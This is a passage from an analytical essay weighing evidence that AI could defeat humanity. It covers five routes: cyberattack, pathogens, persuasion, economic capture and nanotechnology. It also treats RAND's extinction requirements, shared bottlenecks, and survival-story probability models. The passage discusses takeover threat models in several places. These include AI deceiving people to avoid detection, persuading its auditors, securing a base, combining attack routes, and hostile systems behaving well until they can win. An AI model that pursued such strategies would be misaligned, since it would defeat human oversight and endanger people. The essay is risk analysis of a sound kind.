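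AI agents also struggle to direct research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested them on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents had to choose the next experiment without seeing what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small, was run by a company, and marks agents by their agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not have been the best choice. Still, it suggests that AI's research judgement lagged behind its knowledge as recently as September 2026.

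AI companies have been more cautious than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that one reason was that, in the company's own trials, AI had notably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, though earlier trials of this type had sometimes involved only eight to ten people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests for two levels of biological danger, High and Critical. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the same model highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump. An early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them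 all.

These classifications are decisions about precautions, and a company can sensibly tighten its safeguards because it can't rule out a danger. A strict classification is therefore weaker evidence of ability than a trial would be. The trials measure whether AI helps a person, which matters most for misuse, and they are only indirect evidence of what an AI could do for its own ends.

Even if AI solved every problem in the laboratory, a disease alone would not put AI in charge of the survivors. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach everybody, which RAND has examined in a separate study. So pathogens alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe that humanity would survive, but the case that they could defeat humanity is much weaker.

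### Persuasion

Of the five routes, persuasion has been studied in the largest experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the AI's position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. When told only to be as persuasive as it could, the AI moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. One month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

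The study is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal weaknesses. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a modest gain of 1.6 points. Special training and better instructions had larger effects, but they also made the AI less accurate.

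Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set AI against people who are good at persuasion. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters among them also had a say in choosing the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. All were less persuasive than AI:

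| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually beat the AI's average. When 43 debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, its lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These two figures come from comparisons within each experiment, so the first differs slightly from the one in the table.)

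The AI won largely by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and listeners mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This fits Karnofsky's argument from numbers better than Bostrom's idea of a superpower, because the AI's lead depended on producing more material than a person can type.

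AI also got people to act, on a small scale. In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after the original conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

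A shift of 13 points on a policy question, or a gift of 21 pence, is far from obedience. To defeat humanity by persuasion, an AI would need people to do what it wanted when the stakes were high, when others were urging them to refuse, and for as long as its power depended on them. The participants in these experiments were paid, had little to lose, and talked to the AI with nobody else in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that the effects would carry over easily to ordinary life. An AI can't always reach the people it wants to influence, people's attention is limited, and it is hard to get anybody outside a paid survey to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

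However, an AI might need to persuade only a few people with the right authority or access, not the public. The average effect on thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how the most receptive person in an important job would respond. The experiments may also understate how persuasive an AI could be after a long acquaintance, since messages between people who already have a relationship can be unusually effective. The 2026 study raises the possibility that an AI with the wrong aims might influence the people who audit it, but nobody has tested this at realistic stakes.

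Persuasion could in principle be enough by itself. Human rulers are no stronger than the people they rule, and they stay in power because enough people go along with them. An AI that could reliably produce that kind of loyalty would need no weapon. The strongest obstacle is that people can change their minds and listen to somebody else, including another AI. There is excellent evidence that AI can be modestly persuasive, but almost none that it can be as persuasive as a takeover would require.

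### Economic capture

No experiment has tested economic capture, in which AI comes to hold or direct the assets that people depend on, such as farms, factories, power stations and the money that keeps them running. The main support for the idea is an argument, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
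2. People keep these systems working in their favour partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because wealth, for example, can buy influence over the law.
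6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because many people, mostly acting in their own interest, grow the beans, ship them and make the drink. They do this because the customer has money, which comes mainly from work that others will pay for. If AI replaced that work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Something similar could happen to a state. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably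 content, and it would have much less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI profits instead.

Nobody would have to plan any of this, because each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Training a worker takes years, while a developer can copy an AI for the cost of the computers it runs on. Labour laws protect human employees, which makes them more expensive, and there are few equivalent laws for AI. People who expect AI to replace them also have less reason to spend years learning a skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive.

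Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy, and most production serves purposes unrelated to humans. This could already be a takeover if it became impossible to reverse. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in extinction.

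This is why economic capture need not involve an attack. The other routes have an attacker, a target and a moment when someone might notice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It finds that much of the work of managing this risk would have to come late, through how society adapts to AI and provides for people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI faithful to its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent gradual loss of control, because owners' wish to beat the competition helps drive the process.

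The route therefore fits awkwardly with the ability claim, which is about whether AI could defeat humanity *if it tried*. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI might end up in control without trying. That would make the ability claim easier to accept, because an AI that did want power could push along a process that was already under way. A takeover also has to be against human wishes, and it is less clear that this outcome would be, since people would have agreed to every step. It probably would, because people can agree to each step without wanting the combined result, as drivers do when they cause a traffic jam.

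The strongest obstacle to this route is that people start with all the power. They own the assets, write the laws, collect the taxes and can forbid an AI to own or run anything. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections depend on one another. A state might protect its citizens' share of the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing those citizens with AI will use their new wealth to influence the state and public opinion. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the protections could fail. Because people's power is greatest at the start and shrinks over time, the argument holds only if people in every country that matters fail to take effective action in the early years.

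The argument also depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalls, or if a political reaction to the disruption slows it, the loss of power might stop well before it is complete.

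About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite these figures to show how much the present economy depends on people. But this dependence has also persisted through a long series of earlier inventions. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI is different because it can replace human thought in general, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about AI that a century of stable figures can neither confirm nor refute.

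Complete and irreversible economic capture would certainly be enough to defeat humanity, but this is almost true by definition, since "takeover" means little more than directing everything people depend on without their being able to take it back. A break-in or an epidemic is a means of attack that might not lead to defeat, whereas defeat is the last stage of economic capture. The doubt is about whether the process would ever get that far.

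### How the routes compare

Advanced nanotechnology has the least experimental support of the five routes, and scientists dispute whether the kind of machinery the attack stories describe is possible. The evidence that AI has the skills a route begins with is strongest for cyberattack, because AI agents have used those skills on a real company. The evidence for persuasion is the next strongest. Its trials are larger and better controlled than anything in cybersecurity, but they show a small and mostly temporary effect. The evidence on pathogens is mixed, and the case for economic capture is theoretical.

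The order is quite different when the routes are ranked by whether success along one would by itself amount to takeover. Economic capture moves from fourth to first, and cyberattack from first to third. As of December 2026, no route was both well supported by evidence and clearly enough on its own. This is a problem for the premise that each route has a real chance of sufficing. It is less of a problem for the ability claim, since an AI could use several routes together, with each supplying what another lacks.

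| Route | Rank by evidence of the skill | What the evidence shows | Strongest obstacle | Could it suffice alone for takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | About 700 agents joined a real attack; a 2026 model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold | Keeping control after people respond | Rank 3: doubtful, because people can disconnect and rebuild |
| Persuasion | 2 | AI beats expert persuaders, but its effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months | Turning changed opinions into lasting obedience | Rank 2: in principle, with far more power than anyone has measured |
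| Engineered pathogens | 3 | Large benefit for novices at a computer; no significant benefit in the laboratory with 2025 models | Practical laboratory work, and then the survivors | Rank 4: unlikely, because disease does not transfer control |
| Economic capture | 4 | A detailed argument, with no direct test | People own the assets and make the laws at the start | Rank 1: yes, if it became complete and irreversible |
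| Advanced nanotechnology | 5 | Least experimental support | Unproven technology | Unranked: too little evidence to judge |

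## Whether the routes are independent

If an AI failed along one route, it could turn to another only if the same obstacle didn't block that one too. Suppose the house with five doors stands behind a single garden gate. A burglar who can't open the gate can't reach any of the doors, however many there are. Opening the gate is a shared requirement, meaning a condition that several routes depend on, so failing to meet it blocks them all. The routes by which AI might defeat humanity seem to have several shared requirements. How much these weaken the many-routes argument depends on how likely an AI is to meet them.

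### Five doors behind one gate

Suppose every route needs the same condition, and there is a 20% chance that the condition holds. If it does, each route succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Each route then has a 10% chance, just as in the earlier example where five independent routes gave a total of 41%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 19%.

A sixth route would raise this to 19.7%, and no number of further routes could take it past 20%.

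Each failure also lowers the chance that the next route will succeed. If the first route fails, the chance that the condition holds drops from 20% to 11%, because its absence would explain the failure. The second route's chance then drops from 10% to under 6%. After four failures, the fifth route has less than a 1% chance, compared with 10% if the routes were independent.

The effect is large here because the condition is doubtful. In the table below, each route's overall chance stays at 10%, and only the chance of the shared condition changes.

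| Chance that the shared condition holds | Each route's chance if it does | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 90% | 11% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

A shared requirement that an AI would almost certainly meet barely changes the overall chance that at least one route works. A sceptic therefore has to show that a shared requirement is hard to meet, not just that the routes have something in common.

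The 19% averages two very different situations. If the condition fails, the AI has no chance, and if it holds, the AI has a 97% chance. Which figure is relevant depends on the kind of condition, because the ability claim is about *sufficiently capable* AI. When the condition is itself an ability, such as carrying out a plan over many months, the claim already assumes it, so the relevant figure is 97%. When the condition is a fact about the world, such as whether people can still switch off the computers the AI runs on, the claim doesn't assume it, so the relevant figure is still 19%.

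### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 three researchers at RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which lists requirements that several routes share. Vermeer, the lead author, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. A single convincing scenario would have proved them wrong. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction and left aside whether it would try.

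They examined three threats that people commonly regard as dangers to human existence. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their verdicts:

- **Nuclear weapons.** They found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.
- **Pathogens.** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.
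- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate large-scale interference with the climate, in this case to do harm. They judged it a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, but they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

So the hypothesis held in one case, had an uncertain result in another and may have failed in the last. It was also hard to refute, because a scenario with even one doubtful step is not "conclusive". In the magazine, Vermeer goes slightly further than the report and calls pandemics a "plausible" extinction threat. Overall, the team thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everybody.

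For the many-routes argument, the requirements matter more than the verdicts. In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

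According to Scientific American, the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

The ability claim assumes that the AI has the aim, but every route still depends on the other three requirements. If an AI had a 70% chance of meeting each of them, independently, it would have a 34% chance of meeting all three, and no list of routes, however long, could raise its chance of causing extinction above that. The percentages are invented, and meeting one requirement might well make meeting the others more likely, since an AI that was good at persuasion could find people to operate physical systems for it. But the example shows the kind of limit RAND's list would impose.

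Two of these requirements also look like routes themselves. Control over physical systems is much of what an AI would hope to gain by cyberattack, and getting people to help is persuasion. If RAND is right, the pathogen route needs persuasion, so the two are not simply alternatives. An AI that couldn't persuade or deceive anybody would then lose both routes at once, contrary to the premise that routes fail independently.

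However, the study is a narrow base for a general conclusion about routes. It found the same requirements in three cases, but only one of them, pathogens, is among the five routes people usually name. It didn't examine economic capture or advanced nanotechnology, and it treated hacking and persuasion as aids to other attacks. Economic capture in particular has little in common with a plot to kill everyone.

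### Extinction or loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on the danger of human extinction, published a reply the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected, among other things, that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that three researchers can't predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are.

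The Observatory's main complaint was that RAND had applied the wrong test. People who seize power usually do it by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and rarely by killing everyone they want to rule. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, by the Observatory's figure, and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Loss of control is therefore the outcome to worry about, and it is much easier to bring about than extinction.

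The example is less encouraging for an AI than it looks. A German army was already in the Netherlands, so the Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could occupy their cities, and Allied armies freed them five years later. A takeover has to be beyond human power to reverse. (If all of humanity lost control, though, it would have no allies elsewhere to come to its rescue.)

Vermeer writes that RAND asked the narrower question because the team wanted to take the risk of extinction seriously. Extinction means the death of everyone, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". Hundreds of AI researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction to be reduced, so it was fair to test the claim in that form. One commenter on the Observatory's reply defended RAND on similar grounds, arguing that switching to loss of control moved the goalposts.

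The Observatory's test suits the ability claim better, because that claim covers takeover as well as extinction. RAND's most persuasive point is that some isolated communities would survive almost anything, but their survival wouldn't stop an AI from ruling everyone else. Although takeover is a lower bar than extinction, the Observatory offers little evidence that an AI could clear it. It concedes that its account of how control might be lost is speculative, and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

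Changing the test from extinction to control also changes what an AI would need. An AI that killed everybody would have to run its own power stations and repair its own computers, while one that wanted only control could leave these jobs to people. But it would need people to obey it permanently. Secrecy would also matter less in some cases, because economic capture could happen openly, with the consent of the assets' owners. The only ability on RAND's list that every route to takeover seems to need is some way to affect the physical world, through machines or people.

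### Ways through the gate

A requirement that several routes seem to share may have substitutes. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose chains of steps appeared earlier, warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together as if every disaster needed all of them. Multiplying makes the whole result zero if any factor is zero, and they think such a strong restriction needs to be justified separately for each pathway. An AI with no direct access to outside systems might still do harm through people who act on its advice. A brief action could have lasting effects even if people switched the AI off straight afterwards.

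According to RAND's study, an AI could meet the need for physical reach through human helpers or through robots capable of a wide range of work. The Observatory thinks RAND put too much weight on robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people instead. A lack of robots may also become less of an obstacle. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and finds that existing good practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger.

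Substitutes for a shared condition can greatly raise the total probability. In the worked example, the shared condition had a 20% chance of being met. If an AI could meet it in any of three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, it would have a 49% chance of meeting it, and the total for five routes would rise from 19% to 47%. These ways may themselves depend on one another, so anyone taking the argument further would have to ask the same questions about them.

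In Karnofsky's account on Cold Takes, the routes share a requirement, although he doesn't put it in these terms. He supposes that AI systems would need at least one secure base, somewhere they could run without being switched off, before they could openly challenge humanity. He thinks there would be many ways to get one, that a fairly modest amount of property would be enough, and that many kinds of attack would then become possible.

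This argument has two stages, getting a base and then using it. Each stage could succeed by any of several routes, but both have to succeed. Someone who accepts that a well-protected population of AI systems could do enormous damage may still doubt that it would ever get that protection, and a longer list of weapons doesn't answer that doubt. Karnofsky would reply that a very large number of skilled and coordinated AI systems would probably find some way. That may be right, but it's a judgement about the first stage, and the number of routes through the second doesn't support it.

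### Several routes at once

Real attackers combine methods, whereas the discussion so far has treated each route as a separate attempt. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together", so no single method may have to be enough. They also pointed out that after a collapse, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even a natural one. Cold Takes likewise says that AI systems attempting a takeover could "mix-and-match" their methods.

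Considering each route alone can greatly understate an AI's chance of success, because the AI could combine them. As a made-up example, suppose that a takeover requires control of machines, cooperation from people and a great deal of money. Cyberattack is best suited to supplying the first, persuasion the second and economic capture the third. Each route has an 80% chance of supplying what it is best suited to and a 20% chance of supplying each of the others. An AI that used a single route for everything would succeed 3.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2). If it made three independent attempts, one along each route, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 9%. An AI that used each route for what it did best would succeed 51% of the time (0.8³).

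The combined attack does far better than the separate attempts could, so even correct probabilities for each attempt alone could badly understate the danger.

But a combined attack needs every part to work, so it loses the advantage of having many routes, which is that any one of them could be enough. If defenders reduced the chance of getting people's cooperation from 80% to 20%, the chance of success would fall from 51% to 13%. A plan with more parts also gives people more chances to notice it. An AI might have other plans to fall back on, but each would need its own assessment, and several would probably rely on the same parts. It would be a mistake to count the benefits of combining routes and also claim that any one route would be enough.

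Multiplying the routes' probabilities also leaves out some effects of combining them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that share a cause from failures that spread from one system to another. Services that rely on the same faulty component may all fail at once without affecting each other. If a communications failure delays repairs to the power supply, one failure is making another worse. An attack along one route could help an attack along another in this second way, by using up the time and people needed for a response. Disturbances that a society could handle separately might then overwhelm it together. Sienicki and Sienicki present this as a possibility and don't try to show that it is more likely than a single overwhelming event.

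### Ability that serves every route

A single improvement to an AI can help with many kinds of attack, unlike an improvement to most weapons. Better planning, for example, would help an AI make money or break into computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on meetings with the Future of Life Institute, describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is changing how global risks "emerge, spread, and interact".

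The routes all depend on how capable AI is, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and someone who is unsure how capable AI will become shouldn't treat them as independent. For any given set of individual chances, this dependence lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds. But it also means that an improvement in AI could raise every route's chance at once. If an improvement doubled each chance from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent routes succeeds would go from 41% to 67%.

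The improvement may be uneven, though. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity while still making poor choices about laboratory experiments. General ability is one strong connection between the routes, but each route also has its own obstacles. General ability doesn't supply missing data or working equipment, or guarantee that anyone will cooperate.

### Defences that cover more than one route

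If each route needs its own defence, a defender who has to block them all is in a worse position than an attacker who needs only one. This disadvantage is much smaller if the routes depend on a shared condition that the defender can make less likely. In the worked example, completely closing one of the five routes would lower the total only from 19.4% to 18.8%. Halving the chance that an AI meets the shared condition would halve the total, even if nobody improved any of the other defences.

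Vermeer's recommendations in Scientific American include both kinds of defence. Fewer nuclear weapons, better surveillance for pandemics and tighter control of the materials needed for harmful geoengineering would each help against a particular threat, whoever was behind it. Research on AI safety could help against all of them. He opposes stopping AI development, which would be the broadest defence, because he thinks the benefits are too great to give up over a highly uncertain catastrophe.

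Emergency planning is another defence that doesn't depend on guessing the route. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider how to prepare for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Their definition of "loss of control" is much broader than takeover, because it includes failures that people might later contain. They argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could help reduce the risk. A protocol that sets out whom officials should call and who has authority to disconnect which systems would be useful whether the trouble started in a bank or a laboratory.

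Defences against different routes also share requirements. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the senior members of the American National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could decide on an international response. If governments can't tell an AI's attack from a foreign state's, their response may fail whichever route the AI takes, and they may even turn against one another. Coordinating any large response also requires working communications. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may rely on the same institutions to prevent a disaster and to recover from it, so losing them would remove two layers of protection at once.

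This makes the shared requirements less reassuring. Whether the AI or humanity has the worse bottleneck is an empirical question, and the answer could change as people come to rely on AI to detect attacks and coordinate their response.

### Survival stories

The many-routes argument has a counterpart in which humanity needs only one thing to go right. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne gave it the form described earlier, with four layers that might save humanity: scientific barriers, a ban on research, safe goals for AI, and people's ability to detect and disable dangerous AI. They call this a "Swiss cheese" model, after a way of thinking about accident prevention. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and disaster happens only if the holes in all the layers line up.

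Humanity can survive by their definition and still be defeated. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction if it happens within a period of a few thousand years, but they don't count the loss of political control alone. In one of their survival stories, AI seizes the Earth and leaves people to live in something like a wildlife refuge, which would be a takeover. A low estimate of destruction in this model could therefore go with a high estimate that AI would defeat humanity.

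Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction implied by the views of several imaginary people. Each percentage below is the chance that a layer works if the layers before it have failed.

| Outlook | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Detection and disabling | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
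| Hopeful about AI's goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the chance of working that the pessimist does, and so gets a chance of destruction 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing each story make strong optimism unreasonable, and that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. They point out that someone who is 80% sure AI will never become extremely powerful still leaves a 20% chance that it will. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, that person must also be at least 75% sure that safe goals or human control would save us if it did.

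The calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier layers failing. But people may mistakenly use the probabilities they would give each layer on its own. Cappelen and colleagues say that the stories face "structurally independent" challenges, but they also admit some overlap. For example, a conflict between AI and people would make it harder both to give AI safe goals and to keep it under control.

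Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this overlap raises the estimate. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If half of the moderate optimist's 50% chance that oversight works depends on such systems, only 25% is left once the attempt to give AI safe goals has failed, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi adds that a ban on research is a crude way of controlling AI. If oversight divides equally into methods that need safe AI, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, only the last kind remains once the ban and the attempt to give AI safe goals have both failed, and the chance of destruction becomes 10.4%.

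These figures are useful as a warning about overlap, but less so as a correction to the original estimate. The original model's 50% for oversight already assumed that the other layers had failed, so a careful person would have allowed for the overlap when choosing it. Grossi also relies on the principle that someone with no information should treat the possibilities as equally likely, which he acknowledges is controversial. But the direction of the effect is right. Layers of protection that fail for the same reasons protect less than their number suggests, and routes that fail for the same reasons are likewise less of a threat than their number suggests.

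Grossi has more serious doubts about unknown possibilities. If the moderate optimist adds a layer for survival stories nobody has thought of and gives it a 50% chance, the chance of destruction halves to about 3.1%. If that layer turned out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the chance of destruction would fall to 0.4%, a sixteenth of its starting value, even though nothing about AI had changed. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for giving a single number or even a range. Lists of attack routes have the same weakness in the other direction, since five undiscovered and independent routes at 10% each would raise the total from 41% to 65%.

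He also points out that trying one form of protection can change the chances of another. If people tried to ban AI research and failed, research might lose its funding while AI went on improving itself, and people would understand less about the systems they needed to control. An AI might also learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and treat them as a threat.

A failed attempt at one route might also close several others by alerting people. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and nobody could have avoided it with a small change to the system. But a failed attempt might close no other routes, because people often tolerate great harm from technology they find useful. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. AI agents plainly carried out the attack on Hugging Face in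 July 2026, yet OpenAI had a more skilled model by September. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to cause only scattered trouble and otherwise behave well until they have a real chance of winning, which would leave people with few failures to learn from.

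## What a concrete attack story can show

When real failures are scarce, people have to study imaginary ones, such as those in concrete attack stories. A story can work well for one purpose and be worthless for another, so it makes sense to ask what the author wants to establish with it before arguing, as readers tend to, about whether it is realistic.

### Four uses of a story

An author might offer a story of AI defeating humanity as any of these:

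- An existence proof is one worked example that shows something is possible, without showing that it is likely. A critic refutes it by finding a step that could not happen. Showing that the events are improbable isn't enough. RAND's team wanted a story of this kind when it looked for a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.
- A sample is one case drawn from all the ways the future might go, much as a pollster picks a voter. One sample proves little, but a large number could show how often AI would win. A critic refutes it by showing that the author chose unfairly, for example by throwing away every draft in which people won.
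- A forecast is a claim that these events, or something close to them, will probably happen. Events can refute it, and a critic can attack it in advance by showing that any one of its steps is unlikely.
- An illustration helps readers understand an argument that the author has made on other grounds. Mistakes in the details don't refute it. It fails if the ending depends on something the argument doesn't provide, such as a world in which every human being is a fool.

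Suppose a security consultant tells a bank manager a story in which thieves come in through the roof. If the manager replies that no thief in the town has ever used a roof, the story looks poor as a forecast but is still good as an existence proof. If the roof turns out to be a metre of solid steel, the existence proof fails too. But if the consultant only wanted to illustrate that the bank has forty entrances and two guards, neither objection answers the point, because the two guards still have to cover all the other entrances.

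Forecasts of disaster are especially hard to judge by results. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that any strong enough argument for such a risk will probably change what people do and so help prevent the disaster. If people took precautions because of an attack story and the attack never happened, the story could still have been right about what would have happened without those precautions.

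People can also switch between treating a story as a forecast and treating it as an illustration without noticing. A reader becomes more confident that AI would win after reading a gripping story, as if it were a forecast. A critic then points out that several of its events are far-fetched, and a defender answers that it was only an illustration. That answer is fair, but it means the reader should drop any confidence that came from the story alone.

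### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody needs a story to know how a conflict with a superintelligence would end. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. They call questions about the path "hard calls".

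A story with ten turning points, each as uncertain as a coin toss, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming true. If 1,000 of the 1,024 possible stories end with AI in control, that ending has a 98% chance, even though each story is very unlikely. If only 100 end that way, the chance is 10%, though each story is exactly as unlikely as before. So neither the improbability of one story nor the existence of many others shows how likely AI is to defeat humanity. That depends on the proportion of stories that end in defeat, which has to be estimated some other way.

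Yudkowsky's usual example is chess. A player can easily predict that a far better program will win, but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well.

That prediction is reliable because chess players have a system of ratings, calculated from the results of past games. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

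points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody needs to know any of the moves to use the formula, but somebody did need a very long record of games to establish that it works. There is no record at all of civilisations playing against superintelligences.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. In the real world nobody knows all the rules, which may well favour an AI that discovers them faster. Yudkowsky has compared humanity's position to that of eleventh-century people given the design for an air conditioner. They might build it and still be astonished by the cold air, because they don't know the law of nature it uses. This is a good reason to expect surprises from something much more intelligent than we are. But unknown rules also make the outcome harder to predict, since nobody can say in advance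 whether any of them would let an AI win a war.

Both chess players can also see the whole board. An AI would have to act without knowing what people had kept secret, how a particular official would react or whether an untested device would work. Hidden information and luck usually help the weaker side. A novice would almost never beat a champion at chess but would win many hands of poker against one.

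Chess also starts with equal forces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start out owning nearly everything. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment on how much such an advantage is worth. Its author played against a chess program that started without some of its pieces. With an extra queen, the author won easily. With two extra bishops, the author lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth. With an extra rook, which by the usual scoring is worth only one point less than two bishops, the author lost about 20 games in a row.

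This was one person playing one program, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the experiment suggests that a large enough material advantage can beat a much stronger player, and that an advantage only slightly smaller can be nearly useless. Chess can't show whether humanity's advantage over AI would be more like a queen or a rook.

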